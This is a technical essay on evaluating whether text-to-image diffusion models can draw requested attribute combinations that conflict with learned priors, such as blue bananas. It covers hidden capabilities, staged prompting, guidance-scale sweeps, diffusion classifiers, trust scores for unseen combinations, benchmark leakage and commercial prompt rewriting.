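Suppose a generator is asked for a blue banana 30 times and draws two blue bananas and 27 yellow ones. It draws 29 blue shirts in 30 attempts, so it can produce blue when asked. Doubling the guidance scale gives three blue bananas, which is no real improvement. Starting with the crescent-shaped toy gives 21. The generator can therefore draw blue bananas, and most likely the word "banana" sets the colour in the early steps.

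A success is stronger evidence than a failure. Twenty-one blue bananas show that the generator can draw the pair, but getting none might only mean that the stand-in was badly chosen. "Never learned" is therefore the hardest cause to establish, because testers can infer it only after every other attempt to produce the pair has failed. The causes can also overlap, since a strong prior may be why an ordinary prompt doesn't bring out an ability the generator has.

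### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A generator can acquire an ability well before ordinary requests elicit it, as Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained small diffusion models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether the models could draw small blue ones. Requests gave the colour and size as numbers, so text encoding errors could not cause a failure.

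Early in training, the generators drew a combination from their training data instead of the requested one. When asked for a small blue circle, they tended to draw a small red one if the two sizes differed more clearly than the two colours, and a large blue one if the colours differed more clearly. A tester who stopped at this stage would conclude that the generators could only repeat combinations from training.

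Park and colleagues saved copies of the generator throughout training and tried three ways of asking each copy for a small blue circle. One was the ordinary request. Another, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour. If the blue circles in training had red, green and blue values of about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), for example, they asked for bluer shades, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The third changed the list of numbers, *h*, into which the network converts the request:

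$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

Here *h*<sub>blue</sub> and *h*<sub>large</sub> are the parts of *h* that correspond to "blue" and "large", and *α* and *β* set how much to add or remove.

With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either intervention, the generators succeeded consistently from about 6,000 steps on.

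The researchers tried five shades and several values of *α* and *β*, which gave the interventions more chances to succeed than the ordinary request had. However, none of the methods worked on copies of the generator from much earlier in training. This is the crucial control because it shows that the interventions could not make the generator draw a small blue circle before it had learned how. Stronger guidance did not remove the transition and seemed to help only after it.

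The component that converts the request into *h* was part of the obstacle. When Park and colleagues took this component from the end of training and put it into earlier copies of the network, ordinary requests started to work at about the same point in training as the interventions in some runs, but not in others. In the runs where this happened, the rest of the network could already draw the circle but had lacked a usable signal.

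A similar gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. A generator trained without photographs of women in hats still drew mostly bareheaded women when asked for hats, even after two million training steps. Changing the internal signal produced the hats, with accuracy rising after roughly 500,000 steps. An ordinary conflict test would have recorded a high reversion rate, from which a tester could wrongly conclude that the generator couldn't draw women in hats.

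A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a generator can't draw the picture. But Park and colleagues define ability broadly, counting a generator as able if any way of getting the picture from it works, including adjusting its internal signal. This definition suits someone deciding whether to retrain the generator, but a generator that needs such an adjustment is no more useful to someone who can only type a prompt than one that can't draw the picture. The evidence also comes mainly from simple shapes, and the method assumes that an attribute corresponds to a single direction in the network's internal numbers.

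An intervention that involves training is harder to interpret. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) reports that text prompts alone could not make fine adjustments to continuous attributes, such as the volume of the fluid-filled spaces in a brain scan. Attaching a trained side network to the same frozen text-to-image model gave much better control. The side network is a half-size copy of the model's noise estimator and was trained on labelled images, so it may have added the ability rather than revealed one the frozen model already had.

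### How incomplete captions tie a colour to a name

Park and colleagues also showed how captions can cause this kind of failure. They trained generators on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, hiding the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle.

With no words hidden, the generator drew a blue triangle. The triangle turned purple as the word was hidden more often, and was red when the word was hidden every time. The generator had learned red as part of the meaning of "triangle". With half the words hidden, ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerating the colour gave 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps.

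Captions for bananas probably have the same effect. People seldom write "yellow banana", so the captions do little to teach a generator to separate the colour from the fruit. The purple triangles also show that a generator can blend a prior with a request. In that case, it makes little sense to measure the share of requests it follows.

### Keeping the prior out of the early steps

The stand-in experiment in the table comes from work by Huberman and colleagues on what they call contextual contradictions. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the generator associates A with a third concept that is incompatible with B. Butterflies and beehives are compatible, but the generator associates butterflies with flowers, and a butterfly sitting on a flower is not in a hive. Similarly, "banana" contradicts "blue" because the generator associates bananas with yellow.

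Their remedy relies on the order in which a picture forms. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the prompt, looks for a contradiction and writes up to three prompts for different stages of sampling. For "a lion is doing a handstand", the generator FLUX.1-dev receives three prompts over 50 steps, all set in a park:

| Steps | Who is doing the handstand |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A man |
| 5–6 | A man in a lion costume |
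| 7–50 | A lion |

Starting with a man fixes the pose before the word "lion" can lead the generator to draw four legs on the ground. By the time the lion is introduced, the layout is fixed, but the fur and face can still change. The same approach works for colour. For "Shrek is blue", sampling starts with "a blue ogre", since ogres have no fixed colour. It also works for a coin floating on water, where sampling starts with a floating leaf.

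GPT-4o also scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the original prompt, and Huberman and colleagues rescaled the scores to 20–100. Whoops! is a public set of 500 prompts that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard contains 100 of its hardest. ContraBench has 40 new prompts with contextual contradictions.

| Generator | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.85 | 44.30 | 57.16 |
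| FLUX.1-dev with staged prompts | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

On the original scale, the largest gain is from 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5, so many pictures were still wrong. These scores don't measure accuracy on conflict tests, and GPT-4o was judging pictures made from its own prompts. However, in a separate study with 61 participants and 24 prompts, people also preferred the staged version to ordinary FLUX.1-dev for accuracy, 81% of the time.

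The gains are good evidence that the class prior causes much of the failure in the early steps, because the network's weights are unchanged and, in the lion example, the original request controls 44 of the 50 steps. The effect of timing is consistent with this explanation. Switching to the full prompt too early brought the contradiction back, and when the switch came too late, the full prompt changed only fine details. Moving the switch by up to one step hardly affected the Whoops-Hard score (62.06), but moving it by up to two steps lowered the score to 58.46.

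The stand-in prompt "A man is doing a handstand" keeps the lion prior out of the early steps, but it also supplies the pose, so the generator only has to turn the man into a lion. To separate the two effects, a tester could start with a vaguer prompt, such as "a figure in a park". If that works just as well, keeping the lion out of the early steps is enough. If only the handstand prompt works, the generator also needs to be given the layout.

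Huberman and colleagues also sorted the failures that remained. They attributed 63.3% to a badly chosen stand-in, 33.3% to the generator's own limits and 3.3% to bad timing. These percentages would fit a sample of 30 pictures. Correcting the stand-in by hand fixed many cases in the largest group. One case they attributed to the generator's limits was an empty swimming pool, which it could not draw even with suitable prompts. The prior might still explain that failure, since pools in photographs are nearly always full, and a stand-in used in the early steps can't help if the generator adds the water back in later ones.

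The staged prompts barely changed FLUX.1-dev's score on ordinary requests, which was 93.46 without them and 93.06 with them. For these requests, GPT-4o usually returned the original prompt. Replacing an object's name with a description, as CF-World did, is a similar way to avoid the name's associations, but the description stays in place throughout sampling.

### Sweeping the guidance scale

In a guidance sweep, the tester repeats the conflict request at several guidance scales with the same seeds. A simple calculation shows what to expect. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Classifier-Free Guidance for Counterfactual Diffusion Models*, give the distribution that guidance aims for:

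$$p_s(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^s$$

Here *x* is the picture, *c* the request and *s* the guidance scale, with no exaggeration at *s* = 1. If every banana is either blue or yellow, the odds of blue against yellow at scale *s* are

$$O_s = O_0\left(\frac{O_1}{O_0}\right)^s$$

where *O*<sub>0</sub> is the odds among bananas that the generator draws with a blank prompt, and *O*<sub>1</sub> is the odds with the request at *s* = 1. Suppose one in ten of the bananas from blank prompts is blue, so *O*<sub>0</sub> is 1/9. If the request raises the share to 40%, *O*<sub>1</sub> is 2/3. At *s* = 2, the odds are (1/9) × 6² = 4, and the share of blue bananas is 80%.

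| Imaginary generator | Blue at *s* = 1 | Blue at *s* = 2 | Blue at *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds weakly to "blue" | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| Ignores "blue" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Draws more yellow bananas with the request than without it | 5% | 2% | 1% |

A steady rise means the request was having some effect but the setting was too weak. A flat line means exaggerating the request doesn't help. A fall means the request as a whole pushes the generator towards yellow, which might happen if "banana" has a stronger effect than "blue".

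Real sampling follows this formula only roughly. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) examined classifier guidance, an older method in which a separate classifier steers the sampling. In a simple one-dimensional example, higher scales pushed sampling away from the region where the classifier was unsure. If the same happens with pictures, raising the scale should produce fewer greenish bananas and more that are clearly blue or clearly yellow. The tester should therefore count these blends separately, since conflict accuracy and the reversion rate may both rise only because there are fewer blends.

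The tester should also run the sweep on the control. If blue shirts improve as much as blue bananas, the setting was too weak for colour in general, and the failure had little to do with bananas.

A tester who can change the sampling program has a sharper version of the experiment. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference between "a blue banana" and a blank prompt, which includes everything that makes a banana look like a banana. Using the neutral request in place of the blank leaves only the effect of the word "blue":

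$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z,\text{banana}) + s\,[\epsilon(z,\text{blue banana}) - \epsilon(z,\text{banana})]$$

If the bananas stay yellow at every value of *s*, the color word probably has little useful effect on the network's estimates when "banana" is also in the prompt.

### Side effects of stronger guidance

Raising the guidance scale can also change attributes the user didn't mean to change. Suppose a face generator receives two labels, "smiling" and "young". At one step, the "smiling" label raises the corners of the mouth by 2 units, and the "young" label smooths the skin by 1 unit. If the user sets the scale to 3 to get a bigger smile, these changes become 6 and 3 units, so the face also looks younger.

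Xia and colleagues measured this effect, which they call attribute amplification. They trained a diffusion model on celebrity photographs labelled for smiling, sex and age. They then took real photographs, changed only the "smiling" label and had the model redraw the faces. A separate classifier predicted each label from the new pictures. The table gives the classifier's AUC as a percentage, where 50% is chance.

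| Guidance scale | Smiling | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for all labels | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 |
| 2.0 for all labels | 97.7 | 99.6 | 88.3 |
| 3.0 for all labels | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| 3.0 for smiling, 1.2 for the others | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 |

As the guidance scale rose, smiles became easier to recognise, but so did age. At a scale of 3, the classifier's AUC for age was higher on generated faces than the 82.8% it reached on real photographs, so the generated faces looked more distinctly young or old. The model exaggerated whichever age the label gave, rather than making young faces old. In one example, stronger guidance towards a smile made a person look older and added glasses.

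The last row shows their remedy, decoupled guidance, which gives each group of labels its own scale:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z) + s_a\,[\epsilon(z,a) - \epsilon(z)] + s_b\,[\epsilon(z,b) - \epsilon(z)]$$

Here *a* is the label to change and *b* stands for the labels to keep. The smile was slightly stronger than with a scale of 3 for everything, and age returned to about its original level.

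The serious weakness of separate guidance scales in conflict tests is that they don't reduce the bias towards typical pairs. With both scales set to 1, the formula is the same as the marginal sampling that Gaudi and colleagues tested on coloured digits, so it has the same bias. CoInD's training penalty does reduce it.

Xia and colleagues' results show that the correlations remain. In their photographs, men were less likely than women to have the "young" label (a correlation of −0.33), although the method treats the two as independent. When they changed only the sex label, using a scale of 2.5 for sex and 1.0 for the other labels, the AUC for age fell from 79.8% to 68.9%. Raising the scale for the other labels to 1.2 made the drop smaller, but they had to find suitable values by trial and error.

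A tester who varies the guidance scale should record the class and several unrequested attributes at every scale. If blue bananas appear only at a scale where the table and wall also turn blue, the setting has made the whole picture bluer.

### Using the generator as a classifier

The tester can also check, without generating an image, whether the generator distinguishes the requested attribute from the typical one. Like Gaudi and colleagues, who measured dependence between labels, the tester compares the network's errors in estimating added noise. For a photograph of a banana recoloured blue, the error should be smaller with the prompt "a blue banana" than with "a yellow banana". Repeating this with many noise samples turns the generator into a diffusion classifier. If the error is consistently smaller with "a blue banana", the word "blue" affects the network's estimates in the right way,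 even if the generator never draws a blue banana.

Findings seem to conflict on whether these classifiers rely on shortcuts. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained diffusion models from scratch with the class as the only label and compared them with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. In the Waterbirds data set, the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a classifier can do well using only the background. In the celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being a woman. The table shows accuracy overall and on the worst group, such as birds on the wrong background.

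| Classifier | Waterbirds: overall | Waterbirds: worst group | Blond hair: overall | Blond hair: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, with classes rebalanced | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Diffusion | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The advantage on Waterbirds is very large, but for hair colour, rebalancing the classes helped an ordinary classifier almost as much. "Avoid" is too strong, since the diffusion classifier still did 17 to 22 points worse on the worst group than overall.

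Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training objective. Once an ordinary classifier can identify most birds from the background, its error is small, so further training teaches it little about the birds themselves. A generator is trained to model the whole picture, so it keeps learning about both the bird and the background. They tested this with language models that classified comments, and found that the training signal for common cases faded quickly in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one.

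The generative classifier's advantage depends on the data. A toy example compared a generative linear classifier with an ordinary one. When the true cue was very consistent, the generative classifier nearly ignored a shortcut that worked 90% of the time. When the true cue was four times as variable, it did worse than the ordinary classifier. The generative classifier favours whichever cue is most consistent, and yellow is a very consistent cue for bananas in ordinary photographs.

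In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2, without further training, to OpenCLIP, a matching model with the same text encoder. They showed each model two objects, such as an orange carrot and a purple eggplant, and had it choose among prompts like "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object".

| Pictures | Classifier | Right colour | Other object's colour |
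|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | Stable Diffusion 2 | 21.2% | 64.0% |
| Natural colours | OpenCLIP | 11.2% | 86.7% |
| Unnatural colours | Stable Diffusion 2 | 61.5% | 33.9% |
| Unnatural colours | OpenCLIP | 61.9% | 36.1% |

When the carrot was orange and the eggplant purple, both models usually chose "purple" for the carrot. The association between carrots and orange causes this error, even though the answer looks like the opposite of following a class prior. The word "carrot" already shifts the network's prediction towards orange, so adding "orange" does little to reduce its error, while adding "purple" helps it predict the eggplant. When the colours were swapped, the association no longer supplied the carrot's colour, and the correct answer became the most common one.

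The mistakes on natural pictures were worst at high noise levels, which correspond to the early steps of sampling. This fits Huberman and colleagues' finding that much of the harm from associations occurs in those steps.

Stable Diffusion 2 also identified the colour of a single unnaturally coloured fruit every time, compared with 77.6% of the time for naturally coloured fruit. The model can evidently match the phrase "purple carrot" to a picture of one, although the test pictures came from another generator and may have had unusually clear colours.

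Fathi and colleagues also had the generator redraw a picture of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. A requested attribute can therefore end up on the wrong part of the image. Similarly, when Okawa and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for an unusually coloured panda, it changed the background. If a prompt for a blue banana produces a yellow banana on a blue plate, the tester should record that the plate is blue, because the request did have an effect.

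### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies have compatible findings on associations between objects and attributes. Li and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers relied less on shortcuts than ordinary classifiers did, and Fathi and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers mixed up attributes less often than OpenCLIP did. Both studies also found many remaining errors. They differ in whether they emphasise the improvement or the errors.

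Results on backgrounds appear to conflict. Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier did far better than an ordinary classifier when birds appeared on the wrong background. In Fathi and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% when the background's colour changed and to 72.4% when its texture changed. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%.

The baseline classifiers may explain much of this difference. Li and colleagues trained their ordinary classifiers only on a small dataset in which the background predicted the class well, while OpenCLIP was trained on a huge web collection with far more varied backgrounds. The diffusion models also differed, since one was trained with a few class labels and the other with captions that may describe the whole scene. Testing all four classifiers on the same altered pictures would help show which difference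 matters.

The scoring method also exaggerates some shortcuts. A diffusion classifier adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Fathi and colleagues found the same problem with large objects. Stable Diffusion 2 scored 95.3% when the largest object favoured the right answer and 58.5% when it favoured the wrong one. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8%. A tester checking the colour of a banana should therefore use a picture in which the banana is large, or count only the error inside the banana's outline.

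A perfect result on the classification test wouldn't show that the generator can draw a blue banana from scratch. In that test, the network receives a noisy picture that already contains some blue. When it draws, it starts from pure noise, and the word "banana" can shift the colour towards yellow before there is any blue to preserve. If a generator recognises blue bananas but draws yellow ones, the tester can largely rule out a misunderstood request and move on to the stand-in and the guidance sweep.

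## What these tests cannot establish

A conflict test shows whether a picture has the requested class and attribute value, but not whether the rest of the picture is right. If that pair is absent from the training set, there are no training pictures of it to compare the result with. *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* (Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rest of the training data can't make up for the missing pictures without further assumptions.

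The proof concerns the whole distribution of correct pictures for a combination, meaning what they look like and how often each variety occurs. If the combination is absent from the training data, many different distributions fit those data equally well, so the correct one is what statisticians call non-identifiable. No score calculated only from those data can establish that a generator's pictures match it.

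### Two attributes that always occur together

Suppose a training set contains only yellow bananas and blue blueberries. A program describes each picture by a single number, which averages 0 for the bananas and 10 for the blueberries. The difference of 10 could come from the fruit, the colour or both.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the fruit | Effect of changing the colour | Predicted average for blue bananas |
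|---|---|---|---|
| Only the colour matters | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both matter equally | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the fruit matters | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and more pictures of the same two pairs would not help to choose between them. Demirel and colleagues make the same argument with four attributes that always change together.

The example can be extended with yellow blueberries, which average 4. Changing from yellow bananas to yellow blueberries adds 4, and changing the blueberries from yellow to blue adds 6. If colour has the same effect on bananas, blue bananas should average 6, but only pictures of blue bananas could test that assumption.

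For everyday objects, people supply such assumptions. They know what bananas and the color blue look like, so they can usually agree on whether a picture shows a blue banana. Conflict accuracy depends only on that agreement, so the proof doesn't undermine it. The limit is much more serious in science, where a researcher may want to see how a type of cell responds to a treatment that nobody has tried on it.

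### What reference coverage allows

Demirel and colleagues also identify a condition, reference coverage, under which some comparisons remain possible. The training data must include one reference combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. In the example above, the yellow blueberry is the reference. Changing only its fruit gives a yellow banana, and changing only its colour gives a blue blueberry. Both are in the data, so the condition holds even though blue bananas are absent.

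The smallest number of combinations that can meet the condition is

$$N_{\text{ref}} = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(|A_k| - 1)$$

where *K* is the number of attributes, counting the class as one of them, and |*A*<sub>k</sub>| is the number of values of attribute *k*. For ten digits in ten colours, 19 of the 100 pairs are enough.

With reference coverage, a program can judge a picture one attribute at a time, but it can't determine whether the picture looks as a blue banana should. It can use blue and yellow blueberries to check whether the picture is closer to blue than to yellow, and yellow bananas and yellow blueberries to check whether it is closer to a banana than to a blueberry.

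### The trust score

Demirel and colleagues turned this idea into a trust score for individual pictures. A pretrained network converts each picture into a list of numbers, *y*. The realism term, *R*, measures how far *y* is from the average real picture, allowing for how much real pictures vary. The faithfulness term, *F*, starts from a margin for each attribute *k*:

$$m_k = D_k(t) - \min_{u \neq t} D_k(u)$$

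Here *t* is the requested value and *D*<sub>k</sub>(*u*) is the distance from *y* to the average real picture with value *u*. If a picture is 4 units from the average for blue and 9 from the average for the nearest other colour, the margin is −5, so blue is the best match. The program rescales each margin using real pictures and averages the results to get *F*. The trust score is *R* + *F*, and lower is better. If the request is for a blue banana, a realistic yellow banana would raise *F* and a blue smear would raise *R*.

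The score can be unreliable in conflict tests. To use more data, it compares a picture with the average of all real pictures that have a given value, including those that differ from the reference in other attributes. This works if the other attributes are balanced. But if nearly all the blue pictures show blueberries, the average blue picture looks like a blueberry, and a blue banana may get an unfairly poor score for colour. On real pictures, this average led to the same decision as an average of only the matching pictures at least 99% of the time for four face attributes and for cell type, but only 80.3% of the time for gene-silencing treatments, many of which look alike.

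Demirel and colleagues tested the score on celebrity faces and on microscope images of cells. The faces had four yes-or-no attributes (male, smiling, blond hair and eyeglasses), and training included only the reference and the four combinations with a single "yes". The cell images covered four cell types and 1,138 gene-silencing treatments. The researchers accepted a generated picture if it scored better than the worst 5% of real pictures. They then measured quality with the Kernel Inception Distance, which, like FID, compares sets of real and generated pictures.

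| | Faces | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 16 | 50 |
| Of these, absent from training | 11 | 25 |
| Generated pictures accepted | 55–59% | 4–6% |
| Reduction in distance from real pictures, compared with random selection | 39–44% | 39–42% |
| Rank correlation between average score and distance, across combinations | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |

The score was therefore good at ranking pictures and combinations, but a separate program that measures cell shape and texture gave more modest results. For combinations absent from training, selection reduced the excess distance from typical real cells by 18% to 29%. The selected pictures were still 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations further from typical real cells than real cells normally are, compared with less than 0.1 for combinations seen in training.

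The correlation also depends on the choice of network. For cells, it fell to about 0.05 with OpenPhenom, a network designed for microscope images. Demirel and colleagues could discover this only because they had real pictures of the combinations they had left out of training, which a tester does not have when a combination is truly absent.

### Attributes that help define the class

For some requests, people can see the picture clearly and still disagree about whether it meets the request. Many requests fall between the impossible and the merely unusual. Huberman and colleagues give a girl smiling and frowning at once as an example of the impossible, and someone crying at Disneyland as an example of the unusual.

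Drying turns a grape into a raisin and also wrinkles its skin. If a tester asks for a smooth raisin and gets something like a grape, the generator may have failed to draw a raisin, or it may have drawn the only thing a smooth raisin could be. A similar problem arises when one part of a scene affects another. *DiffusionCounterfactuals* (2024) tests image generation on data sets whose attributes affect one another, including scenes with sunlight and shadows. If someone asks for a long shadow at noon, the generator could lower the sun to lengthen the shadow, keep the sun high and draw a long shadow that breaks the laws of optics, or draw the usual short shadow.

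The tester can reduce the problem by stating what should stay fixed, as in "the sun is directly overhead, but the shadow is long". If people still disagree about which pictures satisfy the request, the tester should drop the pair.

### Test prompts that reach the training data

Once a test is public, its prompts or similar ones can end up in later training sets. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) measured the effect on GenEval, a standard set of 553 prompts with wording such as "a photo of a" followed by a colour and an object. BLIP3o-60k, a training set made with GPT-4o, contains 7,000 examples that nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. A generator scored 84.95 on GenEval when fine-tuned on the full set and 80.88 when fine-tuned without those examples. The score on another test, DPG-Bench, hardly changed, so having less training data probably didn't cause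 the drop.

Leaked pictures also change what the score on a conflict test means. If a company adds pictures of blue bananas to its training data, the new generator may be able to draw them, and a high score for blue bananas would then be correct. But the score would no longer be evidence that the generator can combine colours and fruits it hasn't seen together. Pictures of clocks showing times other than 10:10 are an obvious candidate for adding to training data, because generators' failure to draw them is so well known.

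When the training data are open, the tester can search them, but a search for exact matches alone can miss near copies. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes a search of 118,287 captions that found no exact copies of prompts from GenEval or DPG-Bench. A looser search found 186 captions that nearly matched GenEval prompts and five that nearly matched DPG-Bench prompts. *Draw and Tell* (2026) adds searches for test prompts inside longer texts and for texts that contain both of the coloured objects in a prompt. None of these searches would find a picture of a blue banana if its caption didn't mention the colour, so the tester also has to search the pictures.

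For closed generators, the best protection against leaked test items is to create new ones. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) does this by sampling elements such as a subject and a setting, then having a language model turn them into a prompt. A conflict test needs new pairs of object and attribute, since rewording "a blue banana" doesn't help if that pair has leaked. A tester can also keep some pairs unpublished and compare scores on these with scores on equally difficult published pairs. However, sending a prompt to a commercial service reveals it to the company, so the private pairs need replacing from time to time.

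### Products that rewrite prompts and select pictures

Many commercial products change a prompt before drawing the image. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model automatically revises each prompt. In the guide's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a "heartwarming style". Microsoft tells Azure customers that they can't turn off prompt rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older model.

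Newer systems do more than reword the prompt. Google's *Image generation with Gemini* describes a "Thinking" process that refines the composition before generating the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can search the web and produce several pictures from one prompt. The open system *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) has a prompt rewriter with special instructions for counting and other skills.

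Rewriting the prompt can raise or lower a generator's score on a conflict test. Changing "a blue banana" to "a banana whose peel is bright blue from end to end" might help a generator that would otherwise draw a yellow one. A rewriter could also drop the word "blue", and the tester would then attribute the rewriter's mistake to the generator. With a neutral request, if the rewriter turns "a banana" into "a ripe yellow banana", the tester is measuring the rewriter's default and not the generator's.

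*UniGenBench++* (2025) notes that expanding a prompt can add details that the original test doesn't cover or make some of its questions irrelevant. It therefore updates the questions to match the longer prompt. That suits a test whose designers write the longer prompts, but it would be a mistake when a product rewrites the user's prompt. If the user asked for a blue banana and the product changed "blue" to "yellow", a yellow banana would pass. The tester should always score the picture against the user's original request.

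If the service returns the revised prompt, the tester should save it and check whether it still specifies the requested value. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) uses a similar check, which flags a rewrite only if it contradicts or changes something the user explicitly stated. The tester can then run the original and revised prompts through an open generator, with the same seeds, to estimate how much the rewriting helps or hurts.

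Selecting the best of several pictures can raise a score without changing the generator. If a generator draws a blue banana correctly 20% of the time, at least one of four independent attempts will be right 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), so a perfect selector would nearly triple the measured conflict accuracy. A selector that shares the class prior could instead lower it by preferring yellow bananas. Selection also made pictures from scrambled brain recordings look convincing. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) combines selection with rewriting, revising the prompt when the same failures recur and showing the top-scoring pictures.

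Products can also refuse a request or, as OpenAI explains in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, block a picture after generating it. The tester should count refusals and blocked pictures separately, since neither shows what the generator would do with the request. A score for the whole product is useful to its customers, who never use the generator by itself, but it isn't good evidence about what the underlying network has learned.

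### From tested pairs to untested ones

A generator that draws blue bananas may still fail on pink broccoli. Gaudi and colleagues' improved generator also performed unevenly across absent pairs of digit and colour. Small changes in the task can affect the score as much as changes in the pair. *DraCo* (2025) reports that the generator SDXL scored 0.85 on GenEval when the prompt gave the colour of one object and 0.23 when it gave the colours of two.

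Random sampling allows a limited generalisation. Suppose a tester picks 20 pairs at random from a long list and finds that the generator can draw them all. The tester can then be 95% confident that it can draw at least 86% of the pairs on the list, because if it could draw fewer, 20 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The generator could still fail on about one pair in seven, and the result doesn't extend to pairs that weren't on the list. The calculation doesn't apply if the tester chose the 20 pairs by hand.

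The list should include pairs at varying distances from the training data. In Demirel and colleagues' face experiment, image quality generally fell as the requested combination moved further from the nearest one in training, but some unseen combinations close to the training data came out as well as those the generator had seen. A test that used only close combinations would overstate how well the generator handles more distant ones.

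Failures may not generalise either. *ConceptMix++* (2025) shows that one wording of a request can succeed where another fails completely, and argues that tests with a rigid prompt format may underestimate what generators can do. The hidden abilities that Park and colleagues found are a more extreme case. Testing each pair with several plain wordings would show whether a failure depends on the phrasing.

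### Too few examples to learn from

A generator can fail on a rare pair simply because its training set contains too few examples of it. Twenty pictures of blue bananas might be too few to learn from even if the training set contained no yellow ones. A high reversion rate doesn't rule out this explanation, because a generator that hasn't learned to draw blue bananas may well draw yellow ones instead.

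Someone who can train generators could separate the two explanations by keeping the 20 pictures of blue bananas and varying the number of yellow ones, say from 20 to 20,000, while showing each generator the blue bananas equally often. If accuracy on blue bananas stays low regardless of the number of yellow ones, the shortage of blue examples is probably the cause. If accuracy starts high and falls as the number of yellow bananas grows, the class prior is a much better explanation, especially since the extra pictures should also help the generator learn the shape of a banana.

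With a released generator, the tester can only look for a rough equivalent, such as an object that has no typical colour and is rare in every colour. If the generator can draw that object in blue but can't draw a blue banana, a lack of training examples is a less likely explanation for the failure. The comparison is weak unless the tester can count how often each pair of object and colour occurs in the training data.

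### When following the prior is the right choice

Following the class prior isn't always a fault. Huberman and colleagues call such associations "often helpful", noting that a request for "a duck" nearly always produces water in the background. Someone who asks for "a banana" probably wants a yellow one and would be annoyed to have to specify the colour, curve and stem. The prior also helps when the conditioning signal is noisy, such as a brain recording. If the recording gives only weak evidence that a banana was blue, yellow may be the best guess.

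It is harder to decide what a generator should draw when a request is clear but probably mistaken. Suppose someone asks for "a cowboy with a blue banana around his neck", and 19 out of 20 people who type this mean "bandana". A generator that draws a bandana will satisfy most of them. But if it draws a banana, people who made a typing error will see it and can correct the prompt at once, while someone who wanted a banana and got a bandana may have no clearer way to ask. A conversational product could ask which one the user meant.

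Drawing a yellow banana is still an error when the prompt says "a banana with blue skin", because the prompt states the colour and is unlikely to contain a typing error. The prompt optimiser described above follows a similar rule, since it may fill in what the user left open but not contradict what the user stated. Conflict tests should therefore use only explicit requests. Vague or possibly mistaken requests should go in a separate test that also gives credit for a sensible guess or a question.
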